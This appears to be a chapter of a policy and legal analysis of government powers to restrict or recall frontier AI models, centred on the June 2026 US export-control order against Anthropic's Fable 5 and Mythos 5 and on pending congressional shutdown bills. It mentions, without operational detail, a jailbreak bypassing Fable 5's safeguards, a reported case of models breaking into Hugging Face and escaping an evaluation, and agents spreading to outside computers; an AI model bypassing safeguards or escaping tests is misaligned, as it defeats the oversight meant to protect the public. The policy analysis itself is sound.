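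Some politicians want the EU to rely less on its regulators. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei talked to Jahangir (2026) about the gap left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Clearer rules on who must compensate victims would give companies a reason to act early, even if the AI Office employs few officials.

Pressure from Washington may also explain the Commission's caution. Most of the leading providers are American, and large EU antitrust fines on US technology companies have annoyed President Donald Trump. Virkkunen has acknowledged US opposition to international AI rules, but said the EU would keep enforcing its own. After Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, EU officials renewed their push for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

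No public evidence shows that this pressure delayed any particular step against OpenAI or Anthropic. In the week before its AI powers began, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros, so it was still willing to anger the US government. The safety unit's small size and the doubts about the Act's reach explain the slow start at least as well as the pressure does.

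## The US export-control order that took two models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within hours. The department relied on export-control law, which usually governs what American companies may send abroad. The European Commission has an express power to have a model removed, which the US government lacks, but by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any use of it.

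### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and misuse the model for cyberattacks. The letter's central demand was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News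 Times. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

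Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), more than 100 institutions were approved, including government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline for four more days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government had vetted the organisations using Mythos 5, though, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

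The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic kept coordinating with the government on which other partners could use Mythos 5.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. A company can normally check these published rules to see whether it needs a licence. BIS can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a named item or transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions have often followed. The June letter was far broader because it covered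 every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security allows such a letter where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials presume that any licence application should be refused, so Anthropic was unlikely to get its models back by applying for one.

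This ground is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. A civilian in Portugal needed a licence to use Fable 5, even though Portugal is not on the list. The government could answer that a ban limited to China would not work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through another country. But Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

The other ground is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The U.S. Code expressly mentions "informing a person that a license is required" as one way to impose them. However, the same section provides for several departments to identify these technologies together, with a public comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four Members of Congress from both parties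 asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). That reasonably describes how BIS generally handles such letters, but it leaves open whether section 4817 requires the departments to identify a technology first.

### When using a model counts as an export

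An export ordinarily means an item leaving the United States, but the regulations also cover some disclosures inside the country. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, or a "deemed export", because the colleague can take the knowledge home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens. The "foreign persons" in Lutnick's letter were therefore a slightly smaller group than the "foreign nationals" in Anthropic's public statement.

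A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, for example by letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) applies this requirement to AI models by distinguishing a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to bring under export law, since anyone who has them can run the model. But Fable 5's weights never left the servers that ran it, so controlling them would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. It could also have blocked researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

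Access is much harder to fit into the law. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it. (Legislatures also sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.)

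The government would probably reply that access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology if a Chinese laboratory can copy much of Fable 5's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. Distillation also seems a better reason to limit very heavy use or block particular laboratories than to exclude every foreigner.

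Rozenshtein considers the model's answers a more promising basis for the government's case. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some answers might help a person build controlled tools for cyberattacks. The answers are clearly released, because users receive them. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, and the letter named no controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

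Under the law as it stood in June 2026, the department had a strong legal case for controlling the models' weights but a weak one for restricting ordinary foreign customers' access.

### The case for acting first

Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so public safety depended on its safeguards. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to bypass them. If the flaw was serious, attackers could have used it over the weekend to do irreversible harm, such as breaking into a hospital's systems, whereas customers can recover from an outage. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by a lawyer at Centre Law Group, describes the government's approach as stopping the export first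 and settling the technical merits later.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on the Friday. If this was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to respond.

Anthropic disputed the danger, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could produce everything in Amazon's report. If so, removing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covered only what Amazon had demonstrated. A more persistent user might have got further, just as models do better when tested with larger token budgets.

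The government has published no test results to support its position. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, handles such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and new safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, the order is harder to defend, at least on the scale Lutnick chose.

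### What is known about the motives

The order came during a dispute that began earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The administration then designated the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind those measures "slim". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the California court found unconstitutional retaliation, but that a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

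This history led some people to suspect that the June order was a punishment. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But no public evidence shows that the Pentagon dispute caused the order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, which suggests a wider concern about models with strong hacking skills.

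Other explanations come from unnamed sources. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos reaching a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. That worry would help to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way around Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to restrict a version that was meant to have fewer safeguards.

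### Courts, free speech and secrecy

Challenges to a US agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary or that skipped public consultation. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from these provisions. A challenger can still argue that an order exceeds the powers Congress granted or violates the Constitution, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

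One customer, a Californian legal software company called Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute and asked the court to set it aside. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

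No court therefore ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the government and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reasons to avoid another court case. The government could issue another order under the same power and lift it before a judge decided the export question, unless a challenger won an emergency injunction.

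The free-speech argument is that an AI model's answers are information, and that the government may not normally require people to get a licence before receiving information. Legion also cited a law that protects "informational materials" from controls, but that protection applies to emergency economic sanctions, and Lutnick had relied on a different statute. An earlier case, *Stagg P.C. v. US Department of State* (2019, Midpage), favours the government. A law firm challenged the licensing of technical data under arms-export rules, and the court rejected its claim that the rules were unconstitutional in general.

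A challenge to a particular order might have a better chance of success, especially if the order covers harmless output, such as cooking advice, as well as hacking advice. The government could reply that it left Americans free to use Fable 5 and that Anthropic chose to cut off their access.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. Customers had no warning, and the public learned of the letter from Anthropic and then from reporters who saw copies. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them, which interrupted the kind of work that could have clarified the danger. The members of Congress asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. The department had good reason to keep the technique secret, since publishing it would have helped attackers,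 but that reason does not justify withholding the legal grounds or the standard that a model must meet.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the technique Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. If the failure rate were 1% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But Anthropic adds that answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might catch a user who kept trying.

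The fix, a classifier, also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to new models that matter for national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
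- It will tell officials quickly about serious ways round its safeguards and share the fixes for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale covers how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability.

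It is unclear which of these steps the government required. Lutnick's second letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details. On 30 June he wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a strong word because no US law required Anthropic to get approval before releasing a model.

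Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a similar power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism. By Anthropic's standard, the June order failed at least on transparency, because the company did not receive the technical case against its model in writing.

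### How far this was a recall

Lutnick's order was formally a restriction, because it still allowed Americans to use both models. Anthropic responded by ending both new supply and existing use, which amounted to a temporary withdrawal and recall. Anthropic itself objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The second column below draws on the EU's product rules and the questions from Congress.

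| | A safety recall law would normally specify | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Notice to the company, or immediate action in an emergency with a prompt hearing | Immediate effect, three days after release |
| Grounds | A serious danger to people, property or infrastructure | A risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models |
| Evidence | Findings that the company can see and contest | No technical findings in the letter |
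| Reach | The faulty versions, wherever they put people at risk | Both versions, for all foreign persons |
| Route back | Repairs or tests that allow supply to resume | Negotiation, with no published criteria |

The order's main strength compared with other powers is speed, though the European Commission could act just as fast in an emergency. Negotiation also brought Fable 5 back within three weeks, perhaps sooner than a formal procedure would have. But the negotiation worked partly because Anthropic was willing to cooperate, and another company could not tell from this case what it would have to fix.

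Export law is less suited to dangers a model poses within the United States. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving American criminals in the country, because they are not foreign persons. Export controls are also weak against open-weight models, partly because the regulations exempt some widely published software.

Kessler nevertheless expects the episode to influence other companies. The testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but he told the House committee that BIS can restrict the spread of a developer's models if the developer stays out of the scheme, and that companies now know this. Some may submit their models for testing. Others may start checking their customers' nationality, which would let them keep serving Americans under a similar order.

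## Other US federal powers, and bills that would add one

No US federal statute lets an agency recall a general-purpose AI model because it is unsafe. This is probably one reason the Commerce Department turned to export law in June 2026. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so AI remains subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Some of those statutes give agencies some power over AI companies, and several members of Congress want to add a power to shut down a model.

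### Recall laws for particular products

Each federal recall law covers a particular type of product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to recall vehicles with a safety defect, including one in their software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them an update for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order the recall of a medical device if there is a reasonable probability that it will cause serious harm or death, and a device may consist entirely of software. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can make a company repair or replace a hazardous household product, or refund its price.

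These laws can apply to a model inside a product. For example, if a device misread hospital scans because of a fault in its underlying model, the FDA could have the device recalled, but the model would stay available to every other company that builds on it.

A general-purpose chatbot fits none of these laws well. It is not a vehicle, and it is a medical device only if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Consumer product law applies to "articles", and it is doubtful that a service running on a company's servers is one. That law also concerns death, injury and illness, so it probably would not cover a model that helped thieves empty bank accounts.

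### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any company that treats consumers unfairly or deceives them. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If an AI company advertised on its website that its filters block nearly all requests for malware, and left the claim up after learning that users routinely get past the filters, the FTC could bring a deception case. But the company could settle the case by correcting the advertisement, without changing the model.

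An unfairness case could go further. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company that kept supplying a model after learning that it gave dangerous medical advice might meet this test. Because the FTC must weigh benefits, it would struggle to justify removing a model with hundreds of millions of users, though it might succeed against one dangerous feature. In an emergency, it would need to go to court, because it cannot itself order a company to switch off a model overnight.

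The FTC has made companies delete AI models. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement it agreed to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to pay $1.5 million and destroy any models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

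Both settlements rest on the principle that a company should not keep what it gained from data it had no right to use. The models' abilities were irrelevant, so Kurbo's models would have been covered even if they were harmless. A model that turns out to be good at breaking into hospital computer systems may have learned this entirely from lawful data, and the principle would then give no reason to delete it.

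The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was more closely related to safety. Its facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the FTC accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent this, such as testing the system's accuracy. In a December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It also agreed to monitor any similar automated system and stop using any whose risks it could not control. This amounts to a duty to keep reassessing, with withdrawal as the last resort, but it applies to one retailer and came only after harm had occurred. The settlement's deletion requirement was still about data, since it covered shoppers' images and the models built from them.

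The FTC has since become more reluctant to act on potential harm. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, reasoning that a tool's potential for misuse did not by itself make it unlawful. The same reasoning could apply to a model that had shown a dangerous ability only in tests.

Even so, the FTC is investigating the leading developers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could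 lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. A settlement could require a company to retest its models after release, as Rite Aid's did for its systems, but the FTC would first need a plausible case that the company had broken the law.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government can also refuse to buy a company's products, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. Procurement law allows such designations so that agencies can keep untrustworthy components out of their systems. One of the statutes defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system.

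A designated company can lose a great deal of government work, including work it does through contractors. Other customers can keep using the same version of the model that the Pentagon considers a risk. A designation also does not require anyone to show that the model is dangerous to the public.

Anthropic challenged two designations made under separate laws. It won one challenge in the California court in August, but the appeals court rejected the other by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

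The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is awkward for safety policy, because a provider needs continuing control over a hosted model to repair or withdraw it. A general would understandably not want a supplier to be able to change a system during an operation, but the public would be worse off if providers lost that control.

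### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control letter to Anthropic. Most of it concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, the important part for AI developers, requires agencies to set up two processes within 60 days.

A classified set of tests measures how good a model is at hacking. The tests determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final designation after consulting other officials. Because the tests are classified, developers may struggle to predict the result, and outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

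The other process lets developers offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials can also use it to choose trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, for early access. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. Thirty days is longer than the week or so that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a 30-day review would still end at about the time millions of users start finding out what the model can do.

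The administration reportedly finished the resulting framework in early August but did not publish it. The White House discussed it with AI companies that month, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating developers can still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Anthropic's models during the June order.

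### The White House Accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

The Accord's first deadlines were set in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

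Auditors could become useful if the standards require them to check whether a company retests its released models and acts on the results. If they only have to check for a safety team and a written policy, a company could get a good audit even if its model had become much more dangerous since release. Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards arrive, so the early contracts may need changing.

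### Whether any of this requires reassessment or amounts to licensing

None of these measures obliges every developer to reassess a model after release. The executive order's review takes place before release and covers only hacking. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but this is meant to get flaws in other software repaired, not to track faults in AI models. An older arrangement did allow testing after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government's standards institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", though they did not commit to act on what the testers found. Anthropic's promise in June to tell officials quickly about serious ways round its safeguards likewise helps the government learn of a problem but does not give it a clear power to respond.

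Whether the measures amount to licensing is more contentious. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says the June order showed developers what could happen to a company that displeased the government. It also notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly only after the administration reportedly gave it a "green light" on 8 July.

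Kessler's warning to developers that stay out of the testing scheme strengthens this argument, because a company that hears it will not see the scheme as entirely optional.

But a licensing law makes it an offence to sell without a licence, whereas a developer that released a model without first showing it to anyone would apparently break no federal law. The government would have to respond with another power, such as an export-control letter, which has a weak legal basis for restricting access to a hosted model. The public evidence also comes from only two companies over a few weeks, and both had models that were unusually good at hacking, so it is much less clear that a developer of an ordinary model needs anyone's approval.

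"Clearance under threat" would describe this arrangement more accurately than "licensing". In some ways it is worse for developers, because a licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, gives reasons for a refusal and has to defend them on appeal. It also does less for the public, because a licence can require its holder to keep testing and can be revoked if the product proves dangerous, while this kind of clearance seems to lose most of its force once the model is on sale.

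### Four bills

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the four main bills that would give the federal government more power over advanced models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is the most direct. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose sponsors are led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combines an emergency power with audits and incident reports.

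The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, focuses on testing before release. The fourth bill would ban the most advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar describe it in a one-page summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which is the source for the last row of the table.

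| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | What the government could do | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside structured testing, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a company to limit access or shut the system down, with no stated time limit | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
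| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, supply or internal use for up to 45 days, then for up to 90 days at a time | A hearing at the department, then a federal court once the order is final | Referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Supplying a model above a compute threshold without taking part in government testing | Department of Energy | Keep the model off the market until the developer takes part, with fines of at least $1 million a day | No special procedure | Referred to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025 |
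| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building superintelligence, or developing advanced AI before a new agency has set rules | A new cabinet-level agency | Supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities or the destruction of a system | Not mentioned | Announced on 3 September 2026; not passed by early December |

In the earlier example, a free tool raised a model's success rate against a test network to 60%, but nobody had yet used it in an attack. Each bill would treat this case differently. The Kill Switch Act would give no power to issue an order, because this would not count as an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need evidence that the model could soon contribute to a disaster, which a test result alone might not provide. The Risk Evaluation Act would have had the government test the model before release, but the tool did not exist then. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence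 Act would have an agency monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle and remove the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, so it would probably cover this model and a great many others.

### The Kill Switch Act

This bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million of annual revenue from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a system running, cut off particular users or shut the system down completely, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. DHS would also have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an older version.

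The bill's emergency power requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred", so a newly discovered ability is not enough. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital might not be enough either, since the model would be doing what the criminal intended. Descriptions of the bill often make this power sound broader than it is. For example, a press release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

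The bill might not cover the event that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, but the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reasonably argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled when the models escaped. Congress could easily remove the doubt by covering any effect on systems outside the test.

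An order would take effect while the company appealed. If the Secretary did not rule on the company's petition within five days, the petition would count as denied. The maximum penalty for disobeying an order would be $20 million a day, which a company earning $30 million a day from the model could afford to pay. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for further relief, and this would make the company more likely to obey.

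### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has much more detailed safeguards. An order would have to describe the danger, the restriction and the conditions for lifting it. If the company could remove the danger, the order would have to explain how. The Secretary could target particular users, uses or means of access, so the bill allows staged restrictions that do less harm than a shutdown.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served such an order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the department would have to decide within 30 days, by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April. If the Secretary made the full written finding in time, a final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July and could continue only with a new finding.

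The company could not normally challenge the provisional order in court until the final order was issued. In this example it might have to wait about 40 days, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A similar provisional order could end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it, although the company would have a right to see that evidence at the department's hearing.

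The bill would also restrict the government. According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any federal official who wanted to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk could do so only through the emergency power. This seems to respond to the June letter, but may not fully address it. Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and use export law again, unless a court found that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. The older powers would also remain available for lesser dangers, so the government might have more freedom to act against a smaller risk than a larger one.

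An order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would also bind anyone who knew of the order and worked with the developer to evade it, possibly including a cloud company. These provisions address some gaps in the EU's rules, but they would not retrieve open weights from people acting independently of the developer.

The bill's duties to reassess may matter more than its emergency power. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks adequately. The verifier would also have to report within seven days if "emergent model capabilities" or other new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

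Suppose the verifier decided on 8 October that the free hacking tool had invalidated its last report. It would have to tell the government and the developer by 15 October. The developer would have until 22 October to explain its response, and the verifier until 29 October to judge whether that response was adequate. Both documents would have to reach the government by 5 November. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice lets the provider decide whether a comparable update is needed and allows it "a reasonable amount of time" to make one.

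The bill's main weakness is its threshold. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that most Claude models released in 2026 did not reach, according to the December article by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The government could raise the threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. Unless it did, the bill would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve.

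### Testing before release, and a ban

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Risk Evaluation Act as making government testing compulsory for developers above a compute threshold. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) puts the minimum fine at $1 million per day of violation. Of the four bills, this is the closest to a compulsory version of Executive Order 14409. It would give officials their own evidence about a model before the public had access, and later testers could use the results as a baseline. But taking part would meet the main condition for release, and the bill contains no separate emergency order for a model that later proved more dangerous.

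The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the opposite problem, because its definition of superintelligence may be too broad. Its summary defines the term partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably meet that description, as a critical article in *Reason* (November 2026) contends. On that reading, the bill would require the destruction of products that hundreds of millions of people use. Its sponsors presumably mean something more powerful, but a law with penalties of up to 20 years in prison needs a definition that makes clear which systems developers may build.

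### Should a federal agency have a shutdown power?

Supporters argue that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous system quickly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Turning off a company's own servers may not be enough, because an AI agent may have started programs on other people's computers and customers may run copies of the model elsewhere. A duty to maintain a working shutdown procedure would require companies to consider these problems before an emergency.

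The strongest argument for legislation is that the government has already acted without it. The June order came without published evidence, criteria for lifting it or a realistic chance of court review. A statute could provide for all three. Anthropic itself has called for a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's sharpest critics, accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict models. The center wants any such power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to override an order.

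Opponents can reply that a clear power is easier to abuse than a doubtful one. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the Kill Switch Act. A federal court has already found that the government unlawfully retaliated against one AI developer. An official could also favour a company by shutting down its competitor just before an important launch.

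A shutdown can also cause harm. The Kill Switch Act requires DHS to consider the effect on critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. The provision on emergency power requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident, and does not mention harm from the outage. If hospitals and power companies depend on the model, that harm could exceed the danger from the incident. Security teams might lose their best tool for finding flaws while attackers switched to a downloadable Chinese model. Companies might also report incidents more slowly if a report could lead to a shutdown within hours.

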